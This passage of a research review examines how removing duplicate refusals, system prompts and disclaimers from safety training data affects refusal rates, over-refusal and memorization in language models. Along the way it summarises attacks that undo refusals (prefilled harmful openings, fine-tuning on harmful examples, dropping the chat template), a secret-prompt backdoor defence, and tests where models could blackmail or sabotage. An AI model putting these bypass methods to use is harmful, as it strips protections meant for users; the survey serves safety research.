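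They then tested the pretrained versions of these models, which had no safety training, by starting each response with a refusal phrase and having the model continue it. Without a phrase, the Llama model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma model to 85.4%. When the response began "I apologize", both figures fell to about 14%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", they fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught the models how text continues after a refusal, so safety training could achieve much of its effect by making those first few words more likely.

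Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. They compared the pretrained and chat models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers and found that the predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. The protection can disappear if the response starts differently. When the researchers inserted the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the inserted text grew longer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to models generating text one token at a time, with each new token tending to be consistent with those before it.

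Shallow refusals are also easy to train away. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. Similarity between the safety data and the later fine-tuning data may also matter. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that safety training often survived less well when the two datasets were similar, and rates of harmful responses differed by up to 10.33 percentage points.

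These results suggest that hundreds of copies of the same opening add little to a model's ability to refuse direct requests, since they mostly reinforce a small change in the first few tokens. If so, removing some copies should do little harm as long as the varied prompts remain. This is an inference, because Qi and colleagues didn't vary the number of copies.

Adding training responses that begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal made a model harder to attack by inserting the opening of its response. A developer may include such a recovery example alongside an ordinary refusal of the same request. A deduplication filter that compares only prompts would treat the two as duplicates and delete one, although the model learns something different from each. A filter that compares responses would be more likely to keep both, provided the harmful beginning is long enough to set them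 apart.

### Reasons to keep the wording consistent

A fixed opening makes a model's behaviour more predictable. Kim and Kim measured this with the entropy of the first token in the response:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. On AdvBench, the average was 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B trained with statements and 1.11 for the version trained on rationales alone. An entropy of H corresponds to a choice among e^H equally likely tokens, so the first model had roughly one likely way to begin and the second had about three.

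A defence can exploit a model's tendency to start refusals the same way. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* describes an earlier method that raises the probability of a disclaimer's opening words as the model writes. It relies on those words often remaining among the most likely next tokens during a jailbreak, so it would presumably be harder to apply to a model whose refusals can start in many ways.

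The same regularity also affected harmless requests. On *XSTest*, the model trained with statements had an entropy of 0.25, compared with 0.84 for the other version, so it was more certain about how to begin even though a refusal was often the wrong answer.

Stock wording also makes refusals easy to detect. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which takes almost no computation. In an example from Kim and Kim, a model trained on rationales alone responds to a question about how to blow up a house with "It is highly illegal and dangerous." A search for stock phrases could count this as an answer. A developer who varies the wording of refusals therefore needs a slower way to count them, usually another language model. Otherwise, the safety figures may appear to get worse when the behaviour hasn't changed.

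But a program that learns to recognize refusals from examples can also learn a shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines guard models, which classify requests to another model and its responses as harmful or harmless. WildGuardMix, a dataset for training them, contains 10,651 refusals among its responses to harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". In a second dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". Training on such data can teach a guard model to treat refusal language as a sign of safety, whatever else the response contains. Of the guard models tested, WildGuard was the most sensitive to refusal phrases.

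*When Refusal Looks Safe* contrasts these datasets with Aegis2, whose developers added 5,200 safe responses that explain harms, offer alternatives or redirect the conversation. Merging similar refusals would reduce how often the stock phrase appears in a guard's training data, but it wouldn't add the missing counterexamples, in which refusal language accompanies harmful content.

A model can refuse consistently without a stock apology. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first writes an assessment of the request and then fills in a decision field that controls the rest of the response. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, not just in the first few tokens, and the largest change was near the decision. The assessment can vary with the request, and a program can still read the decision from the field. This format would add some shared text to every training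 example, but a long, specific assessment should keep most examples from being near-duplicates.

### Refusals without their prompts

The shortcut hypothesis concerns a link between prompts and responses, but a model can learn to refuse from the responses alone. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) removed every prompt from the training data and trained the model only on answers and refusals, a method they call response tuning. At test time, the model received prompts as usual.

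The researchers added up to 500 refusals to 1,000 general responses and compared the results with ordinary training on the same data, prompts included. The table shows the average share of harmful requests refused across four test sets when the general responses came from Alpaca.

| Model | No prompts, no refusals | No prompts, 500 refusals | With prompts, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 88% | 92% |
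| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 62% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 21% | 49% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 45% | 90% |

The prompts increased refusals only slightly in Gemma-2-9B but much more in the other models. Their effect also depended on the source of the general responses. With LIMA, a small hand-selected dataset, Llama-3.1-8B refused 85% of harmful requests without prompts and 77% with them. It also refused more harmless *XSTest* requests without prompts (29%) than with them (13%).

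The refusals in this experiment usually stated what the model was declining, such as instructions for committing a crime or violence towards animals, so the response alone gave the model a rule it could apply to new requests. A bare "I can't help with that" contains no such rule. If a filter deletes a harmful prompt but leaves the refusal, a specific refusal may still teach the model some of what to refuse, while a stock phrase probably teaches much less. This is an inference, because An and colleagues didn't test stock phrases without prompts.

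### The training method also matters

Most of the experiments on wording use SFT. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares ordinary SFT with two alternatives. One is SFT that adds written reasoning before the model decides whether to refuse. The other is ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

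The table shows the share of harmless *XSTest* requests that each model refused, then the share of StrongREJECT attacks that succeeded. StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests, most of them disguised.

| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60%, 34% | 43%, 7% | 34%, 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36%, 31% | 1%, 8% | 32%, 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, 7% | 24%, 4% | 32%, 4% |

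Adding reasoning reduced both false refusals and successful attacks in all three models. This is consistent with rationales being helpful, though these models also reason before deciding how to respond to a user. Asking for reasoning only when the model responds seems less effective. When Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to each test prompt, Llama-3.1-8B trained with statements still answered only 41% of the harmless *XSTest* requests, compared with 72% for the version trained on rationales alone.

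The training methods also produced different internal mechanisms. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each model, the difference between its average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. In every model, the directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning.

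Ordinary SFT left Llama and Gemma especially vulnerable to role play and similar disguises. Nguyen and colleagues link this to the components that most affected refusal in those models. Earlier research had found those components to be sensitive to particular words. This explanation would fit the shortcut hypothesis, but they didn't test the link directly.

No single method among the three spread refusal across many components, preserved general ability when the researchers strengthened refusal, and also allowed small, precise corrections. The comparison is limited because ORPO used a different set of 11,179 prompts and the count of false refusals relied on matching phrases. The study also didn't vary how often a refusal appeared, so it can't show whether deduplication would have the same effect under each method. It does show that a result from ordinary SFT may not carry over to a model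 trained with reasoning or preference pairs.

### Rewriting repeated refusals

The evidence on wording supports rewriting repeated refusals more directly than it supports deleting them, because Kim and Kim kept all 256 prompts in every version of their data. A filter that compares responses deletes the prompt along with each repeated refusal.

Deleting repeated refusals and rewriting them affect training differently. Suppose "shoot" occurs in 20 harmful prompts, all followed by the same stock refusal, and in five harmless prompts with helpful answers. Refusals then follow 80% of the prompts that contain the word. If a filter deletes ten of the refusal examples, the figure falls to 10/15, or 67%, but the stock refusal still follows every remaining harmful prompt. This weakens the link between the word and refusing, but it also removes ten harmful prompts from the training data. If the developer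 instead rewrites all 20 refusals, the figure stays at 80% and the fixed opening disappears, which weakens only the link between the word and that phrase. Kim and Kim tested rewriting.

A filter that compares whole conversations tends to keep the same stock refusal when the prompts differ, so any false refusals that come from the repeated phrase may survive deduplication. A developer could instead run the filter on responses to find the repeated refusals, keep all their prompts, and have another model write a new response to each prompt.

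The best-supported rewrite replaces the refusal statement with a rationale that names the request. The four models answered 72% to 83% of harmless *XSTest* requests with this rewrite and 37% to 49% with the original statements. They also answered slightly more harmful requests, 2% to 6% of AdvBench compared with 1% to 2% before. Rotating through 15 statements was less effective and, for Mistral, less safe.

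Putting the statement after the rationale is a possible compromise. With this order, between 54% and 61% of the harmless requests received answers, and AdvBench compliance stayed at 2% or 3%. The response still contains a phrase a program can search for, although a monitor that reads only the opening would miss it.

If the developer deduplicates by response before rewriting, the filter will remove most of the prompts. Even after rewriting, an exact response filter would shrink a set of 256 bare refusals to 15 examples if the set used only 15 distinct sentences. It would keep most rationales that name different requests.

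These recommendations come from small training runs in which safety data made up a fifth of the examples and the models had no preference training. In Kim and Kim's tests, Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which went through a much larger training process, answered 85% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 7% of the harmful ones in AdvBench. Developers can evidently reduce false refusals in other ways, and rewriting may help less in a full training process.

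A researcher could compare rewriting with deletion by pairing every prompt in a harmful set with the same stock refusal, then training three models. One would train on the full set, a second on the examples left after a filter removed duplicate responses, and a third on the full set with rewritten refusals. Repeating the filtered examples until all three sets contained the same number of refusals would separate the effect of losing prompts from the effect of having less safety data.

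## Repeated system prompts and standard disclaimers

Removing copies of a system prompt affects training differently from removing copies of a refusal, because most developers mask the prompt (leave its tokens out of the loss). Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, describe this choice with two weights between 0 and 1. Apart from a normalizing factor, the loss for one record is

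L = −λ_p × Σ log p(prompt tokens) − λ_r × Σ log p(response tokens)

Ordinary SFT masks prompt tokens by setting λ_p to 0 and λ_r to 1. If prompt tokens count toward the loss, a long system prompt can outweigh the response. For a 2,000-token system prompt and a 200-token response, ignoring the user message, the system prompt carries 91% of the loss weight when both weights are 1 and two-thirds when λ_p is 0.2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that counting prompt tokens can cause a model to memorize prompts, and deduplication would reduce that risk. With masking, removing copies of the prompt mainly changes the contexts in which the model learns its responses.

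Masking isn't always the best choice for general ability. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different loss weights, and standard masking never gave the best average benchmark score for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. None of their five benchmarks measured refusals. In longer conversations, some developers train on every assistant turn and others only on the last, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). With training only on the last turn, an earlier refusal is only context, and the model isn't trained to write it.

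### Behaviour that depends on a fixed prompt

If every safety example has the same system prompt and no other example does, the prompt predicts a refusal, and the model may refuse less often without it. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this kind of dependence conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They found that training with a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a learned behaviour from appearing when that prompt is absent.

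The effect varied across the seven experimental setups. In one, irrelevant training prompts partly or fully suppressed some learned behaviours at test time. In another, where models learned to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made both behaviours carry over better. Rephrasing the training prompt in many ways often restored suppressed behaviour, including unwanted behaviour. The experiments tested behaviours such as writing in French or giving bad medical advice, so applying these results to refusals is an inference.

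A behaviour that seems absent may also return under a prompt similar to the one used in training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." These models rarely showed broader misaligned behaviour without a system prompt, but readily showed it when told "You are evil."

Ordinary training doesn't always make a trait depend strongly on the system prompt. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compares methods for preventing a model from acquiring unwanted traits during training. In a model trained without any of these methods, using a different system prompt at test time lowered the trait score by only 6.7 points. With one of the methods, the same change cut the remaining trait score from 33.3 to 4.8.

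Developers can also deliberately make a model's safety depend on a repeated prompt. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024) describes a defence that adds a secret prompt to safety examples during fine-tuning and to users' messages afterwards. Adding the prompt only at test time did not make an ordinarily trained model safer. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that 11 safety examples with a prefix of 150 random tokens restored safety almost to its original level. Varying the prefix would defeat the purpose of this defence, and removing even a few of the 11 examples might weaken it.

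### Safety under a changed template

A chat template is the formatting that marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Like a system prompt, it recurs across thousands of examples and is part of the context in which a model learns to refuse. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested three released chat models with and without their usual templates. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and a similar test set, HarmBench.

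| Model | SORRY-Bench, with template | SORRY-Bench, without | HarmBench, with template | HarmBench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 35% | 12% | 35% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16% | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 45% | 18% | 34% |

All three models were less safe without the template, even though the requests were the same. Their refusals therefore depended partly on the format.

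Training on harmless examples in a model's usual chat template can also weaken refusals. Budathoki and colleagues trained each model on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, using a larger model's predictions as an additional guide. Gemma's compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 16% to 51% when this training used the template, to 39% when half of the examples used it, and to 19% when none did. They tested every version with the template. They suggest that harmless examples overwrite a link between the template and refusing.

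The survey describes an earlier result that fits this explanation. Fine-tuning preserved safety better when developers left the safety prompt out of training and added it back when the model was in use.

Uneven filtering could have a similar effect when safety and harmless examples share a system prompt. Suppose the prompt accompanies 500 refusals and 500 helpful answers, and a filter that compares responses removes 400 of the refusals. The share of refusals after that prompt falls from 50% to 17%. The model might then refuse less often in the context where the developer expects it to be safest, though no one has tested this.

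### More varied system prompts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested more varied system prompts in safety training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the researchers started with reinforcement-learning environments, tasks with a way of scoring the model's responses. Most user messages contained a harmful request or a jailbreak, and most environments had no system prompt or a short, simple one.

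The researchers then made new versions that kept the same user messages but added tool definitions and more complex, varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described a situation in which helping with the harmful request was supposedly acceptable. The tools were never useful for the task.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model either on the original environments alone or on a mixture of original and new ones. They then tested it in fictional ethical dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. These tests differed considerably from the training tasks, in which a user was always talking to the model. Scores improved faster with the mixture, by a margin the researchers call "small but significant."

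The experiment added variety and did not remove duplicates. The tools and system prompts changed together, so either could have caused the improvement. The experiment also didn't compare varied prompts with one long repeated prompt, since most of the original environments had little or no system prompt.

A filter that compared only user messages could still undo this kind of improvement by deleting every new version as a duplicate of its original.

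In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts that people had written for custom chatbots, removed those that partly duplicated others, and applied several other filters. For each of the 1,850 that remained, a language model wrote about five user messages that fit the prompt's rules and five that conflicted with them. This produced 18,497 training examples, with each system prompt appearing about ten times alongside different user messages.

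The researchers combined these examples with seven other sources and compared the mixture with the same amount of data that had generic system prompts. The mixture consistently but modestly improved how well models followed system prompts, and training on preference pairs afterwards improved it much more. The mixture also contained more refusals, tool use and real conversations, so the varied prompts may explain only part of the improvement. Mu and colleagues did not train a model on the prompts they had removed.

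In a related experiment, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, varied the system prompts without changing the examples. They trained models on data in which most examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, such as answering in French and writing in capitals, and only 5% showed the wanted behaviour alone. When these clean examples had varied system prompts instead of one neutral prompt, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under other prompts. The wanted behaviour was about equally strong either way, but the researchers measured it under the neutral prompt, so the test could not show whether it had come to depend on that prompt.

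### Three treatments of a shared system prompt

Suppose 1,000 safety examples contain different requests but share a system prompt so long that a filter comparing whole conversations would match them all. The developer could delete the matches, ignore the system prompt when comparing examples, or replace it with varied prompts. The last row of the table assumes 100 new system prompts and a filter that ignores system prompts.

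| Treatment | Examples left | Requests left | System prompts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete matching examples | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignore the prompt when comparing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Vary the prompt | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Deleting the examples is the worst of the three options. It loses 999 requests and doesn't separate refusals from the prompt, because the one remaining example still contains the prompt.

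Ignoring the system prompt when comparing examples preserves the requests with almost no extra work, but every refusal still follows the same instructions. It can also merge identical requests whose system prompts call for different answers. In 10,000 of the preference pairs that Mu and colleagues used, the rejected response answered the same request but followed a different system prompt. A developer could avoid such errors by comparing system prompts separately and removing an example only if both its system prompt and its exchange match those of another example.

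Varying the system prompt is the only treatment that addresses both the model's dependence on a repeated prompt and the loss of distinct requests. The evidence for this treatment is indirect, and varying prompts takes more work because a response that follows one set of instructions may violate another. The order of the steps also matters, because if the developer attaches 100 long prompts to ten requests each before deduplicating whole conversations, the filter could reduce the 1,000 examples to 100.

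The new prompts should also appear with harmless requests, or the model could learn to refuse whenever it sees a detailed system prompt. Including some safety examples with no system prompt would train the model to refuse without one. Anthropic did something similar when it generated responses with extra instructions and removed those instructions before training.

A developer who always uses the same system prompt might accept some dependence on it in the model's refusals. This is riskier for an open model, since anyone who runs it can leave the prompt out. Developers can measure the dependence by giving the model the same harmful requests with the training prompt, with an unfamiliar prompt and with no system prompt.

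### Disclaimers in responses

Disclaimers such as "As an AI language model, I can't give medical advice" are part of the response, unlike system prompts, so their frequency in the data can directly affect how often the model produces them.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers to medical questions, 300 consist only of the same stock disclaimer, 100 are detailed answers that include a disclaimer, and 600 are detailed answers without one. Disclaimers therefore appear in 40% of the answers. A filter that compares responses keeps one copy of the stock answer and all 700 detailed ones, since one shared sentence would rarely be enough to make two detailed answers match. The share with disclaimers falls to 101/701, or 14%.

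Medical disclaimers have become much less common in the output of released models. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) sent 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

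The average share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models from the same year could differ widely. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

Sharma and colleagues also report that disclaimer rates for questions about medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models, since Gemini 2.0 Flash alone had rates of 26% to 69%, depending on the type of image.

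Newer models still vary in how often they include disclaimers. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models and found a similar disclaimer in 11% of the answers. The rate was below 2% for 21 of the models, but Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers. A later model from the same developer, Qwen 3.8 Max, included one in at most 4%, whether the question came from a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. The questions and models differ from those in the earlier study, so the 11% average doesn't show that disclaimers are returning.

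A model can stop using the stock sentence and still give the advice behind it. In the same study, a language model labelled 85% of answers as recommending a professional. That figure may be somewhat too high, since human coders found such advice in 74% of a validation sample.

No one has established why disclaimers declined. Sharma and colleagues note that developers don't publish enough about their models to link the trend to particular design changes. Deduplication could have contributed, and so could filters for overused phrases (like the one Meta applied to apologies in Llama 3), preference training that favours direct answers, or a deliberate change of policy. Developers could narrow down the causes by counting disclaimers in the training data before and after each filter, and in the model's answers after each training stage.

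## Repetition and memorization

Most studies of deduplication measure memorization, a model's ability to reproduce particular training text exactly or almost exactly. But a model trained on repeated copies of a refusal may also learn its content or pattern without the exact wording, or it may generalize and decline requests unlike any in the data.

| Result of repetition | Example | How to test for it |
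|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word reproduction | The model completes a training refusal about counterfeiting exactly | Give the model the start of the text and compare what follows with the original |
| Reproduction of content or pattern | The model gives the same reasons in the same order, but in other words | Compare the meaning of the model's text with the training data |
| General behaviour | The model declines a kind of fraud that the data never mention | Send new harmful and harmless requests and count the refusals |

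Researchers usually test whether a model has memorized exact wording by giving it the beginning of a training text. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) defines the continuation as memorized if the model generates it exactly while always choosing the most likely next token. Researchers often require a match of 50 tokens, but refusal statements are much shorter, so a model could write the same one thousands of times without meeting that requirement.

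A model can pick up content before it can recite the text. *FictionalQA* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents mixed with ordinary web text. At the start, the models could complete almost none of the documents word for word. During training, their predictions on unseen fictional documents first improved and then got worse. The improvement came well before the strongest models had memorized every document's ending, and the paper links it to learning facts and style.

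### Copies in pretraining data

The best-known evidence comes from web text. Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence advertising wedding designs that occurred 61,036 times in the training part of C4, a widely used web dataset. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicates, and one without repeated substrings. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied exactly from the training data.

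| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated substrings removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

The often-quoted tenfold reduction in copying was measured after one pass through the training data. After a second pass, the model trained without near-duplicates copied about a sixth as much as the model trained on the original data. Copying rose between the two passes in both models trained on deduplicated data, possibly because they had seen every example again, but one run per dataset is too few to be sure.

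Prompting the models with training text made the copying much more visible. When Lee and colleagues gave the original model the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training example, it produced a near-copy of the real continuation over 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data copied less but still reproduced duplicated examples more often than unique ones.

Two later studies, both from 2022 and summarized by Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, related memorization to the number of copies of a sequence in the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found a strong relationship between that number and how often a model regenerates the sequence. Their study and the other, by Carlini and colleagues, also showed that memorization increases with model size and prompt length.

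Carlini and colleagues found that memorization grows log-linearly with the number of copies of an example, according to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates from the text given to a model. Each tenfold increase in copies therefore adds about the same amount of memorization. Cutting 1,000 copies to 100 would reduce memorization about as much as cutting 10 to 1, even though it removes 100 times as many examples.

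Duplicates can also make a model worse at other tasks. Even a small fraction of duplicated pretraining data can harm performance, according to Hernandez and colleagues (2022) and other work cited in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026).

Removing duplicates doesn't always reduce memorization by much. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compared Pythia models trained on the original data with versions trained on deduplicated data. The original 12-billion-parameter model memorized 1.62% of its training sequences, and the deduplicated models memorized only slightly less than their counterparts. The paper suggests that training for one and a half passes through the deduplicated data may have offset some of the benefit.

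Memorization is also harder to separate from general ability than these percentages suggest. *Position* (2026) describes experiments by Huang and colleagues (2024) in which models needed substantial repetition to memorize a text word for word, and much of their recall relied on the same components they used for ordinary language. That overlap may explain why attempts to make a model forget a text often damage its other abilities.

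### Near-copies and paraphrases

A filter that removes only exact copies may leave most of the repetition in place. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted invented 100-token sequences into 100 books, with ten versions of one sequence in each book, and then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books for one pass.

The study measured memorization by testing whether the model's predictions could distinguish sequences inserted into its training data from similar ones left out. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. This test can detect memorization too weak for the model to recite the text.

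| Versions in each book | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten versions, with 32 tokens changed in nine of them | 0.68 |
| Ten versions, with 4 tokens changed in nine of them | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

The nine versions with four changed tokens each raised the score above that of a single copy by about 90% as much as nine exact copies did. A typical near-duplicate filter would still keep them all. If the changed tokens are spaced well apart, an original and its altered version share 76 five-token runs and each have 20 of their own, so their Jaccard similarity is 76/116 = 0.66. The similarity between two altered versions is even lower.

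Near-copies are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences they examined in the Pile, a pretraining dataset, also had a near-copy with at most four changed tokens. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, reports that the same group at Imperial College London later found that sequences with 1,000 exact copies also had over 20,000 near-copies. The group also found that near-copies with a tenth of their text changed had 60% to 80% of the effect of exact copies.

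Refusals that differ only in the crime they mention are near-copies of this kind, so a model could learn their shared wording from the combined examples that remain after exact deduplication. This is an inference, since the inserted sequences were not refusals.

It is less clear whether paraphrases add to memorization. In the journal version of their research, Shilov, de Montjoye and colleagues describe memorization as "predominantly syntactic rather than semantic", so shared wording matters more than shared meaning. But Kazdan and colleagues found that texts with the same meaning act more like duplicates as models become more capable.

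Researchers calculated the direction in which training on each of 1,000 web texts would change a model's parameters, then did the same for altered versions of the texts, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In stronger models, the directions for a text and its translation were consistently more alike than those for two unrelated texts, but in weaker models they often were not.

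These findings are compatible because they concern different effects of repetition. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model remembered particular wording, while Kazdan and colleagues measured what a model would learn from each text. Ten paraphrases of a refusal might barely help a model recite any one of them, but still train it ten times to decline the same request.

Kazdan and colleagues also estimate how much a set of examples teaches when many of them have the same meaning. If the data contain n examples with K equally common meanings, the effective number of independent examples is about

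n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here ρ is the share of an example's training effect that comes from its meaning, as opposed to its particular wording. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for more capable models. Suppose a developer has 1,000 differently worded refusals that cover only 100 requests:

| ρ | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 167 |
| 1 | 91 |

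By this estimate, rewording the same refusals helps less as models get stronger, and a developer would gain more from covering new requests. Rewording could still weaken the link between a stock phrase and certain words in the prompt, an effect the formula doesn't include. The values of ρ in the table are invented, and the formula was derived for pretraining.

The training experiment behind this argument is also indirect. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognize when different texts have the same meaning, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from limited pools. Small pools barely affected the smallest models, but the harm grew with model size.

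### Copies in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning experiments show that memorization can rise steeply over a small number of copies. Noor and colleagues added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 ordinary training examples, with each appearing 1 to 50 times. After three training passes, they prompted the model with the text that had preceded each address or number and checked whether the model produced it.

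Llama-3.2-1B recovered 16% of the values that had five copies, 64% of those with ten and 95% of those with 20. Gemma-2-2B recovered 88% at ten copies. Gemma-3-1B recovered almost none at ten copies and reached 62% only at 50, so the number of copies that leads to memorization varies by model.

Because different values had different numbers of copies in that comparison, Noor and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 values at each frequency. The model recovered none with one copy, 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with 50. In this setting, a filter that kept one copy of each value would have prevented nearly all the memorization.

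A model has to store an email address because the address is arbitrary. But it may memorize much less when it can work out the response from the prompt, as Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) show in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions and computed the loss only on the response tokens. Some responses also had to include a four-digit code, which the prompt either contained or left out.

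At test time, the researchers hid the code in every prompt and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by how likely the model considered them. They express the result as exposure:

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the correct code)

The maximum exposure, 13.29, means that the correct code ranks first. The median reached this maximum with 16 copies when the training prompts left out the code, but was still below 1.2, a rank of about 4,400th or worse, with 64 copies when the prompts included it. When the prompts included the code, the model learned to copy it from them and hardly linked it to the customer.

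A rationale that names the user's request also takes some of its words from the prompt. By analogy, repeating such a rationale may teach the model to identify what the user asked for more than to memorize one fixed text. A stock refusal's words are not in the prompt, so the model has to memorize them. The analogy is loose because a stock refusal follows many different prompts, whereas each code belonged to one customer.

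How well a model memorizes a text also depends on the rest of the dataset. In the same classification task, codes with four copies had a median exposure of 3.36 when every inserted code had four copies. The median for the same codes, still with four copies each, rose to the maximum when other codes had more. A filter that removes copies of one text could therefore change how well the model memorizes another.

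Timing also had a large effect. With eight copies and a constant learning rate (which scales each training update), median exposure was 3.68 when all the copies came in the first fifth of training and 13.29 when they came in the last fifth. When the learning rate fell during training, early copies had the higher median exposure, at 8.76 compared with 1.32 for late ones. Safety data added at the end of a run may therefore be memorized more or less than data added early, depending on the learning rate schedule.

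Conversations seem especially prone to memorization because they share so much wording. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned models for one pass on a million short sequences from each of several datasets. Pythia-1.4B memorized 4.1% of the sequences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but only 0.015% from a filtered web dataset.

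Borkar and colleagues then compared memorized sequences with unmemorized ones that the model had found about equally easy to learn. For each sequence, they counted how often its eight-token runs occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. In the largest group of memorized WildChat sequences, the median count was about 5,100, compared with 105 for similar unmemorized sequences. The researchers conclude that duplicated and templated text drives much of the memorization in conversational data.

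The memorization rate rose with model size across Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, growing as N^0.39 to N^0.83, where N is the number of parameters. The largest model would therefore memorize roughly 4 to 16 times as much as the smallest from the same data. A developer who tests a filter on a small model could underestimate how much repeated text the full-size model will memorize.

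### Post-training data recovered from OLMo 2

The studies above inserted text or looked for exact matches. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined how closely a released model reproduces its actual post-training data. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose developers published all 939,000 of its SFT examples. They had the model generate one million texts resembling its training conversations, then used embeddings to find the SFT example closest to each.

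String matching detected almost no memorization in the model. In one case, the model wrote a mathematics problem from the training data with the same question and correct answer but different wrong options. The string similarity was 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, while the embedding similarity was 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts memorization by a factor of at least ten when near-copies like this one are included.

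OLMo 2 reproduced some examples much more closely than others. Examples seemed more likely to be memorized if they appeared often, such as in different versions of the same problem, or if the earlier training data contained similar ones. The researchers did not vary the number of copies, so they could not separate the effect of repetition from that of the earlier data.

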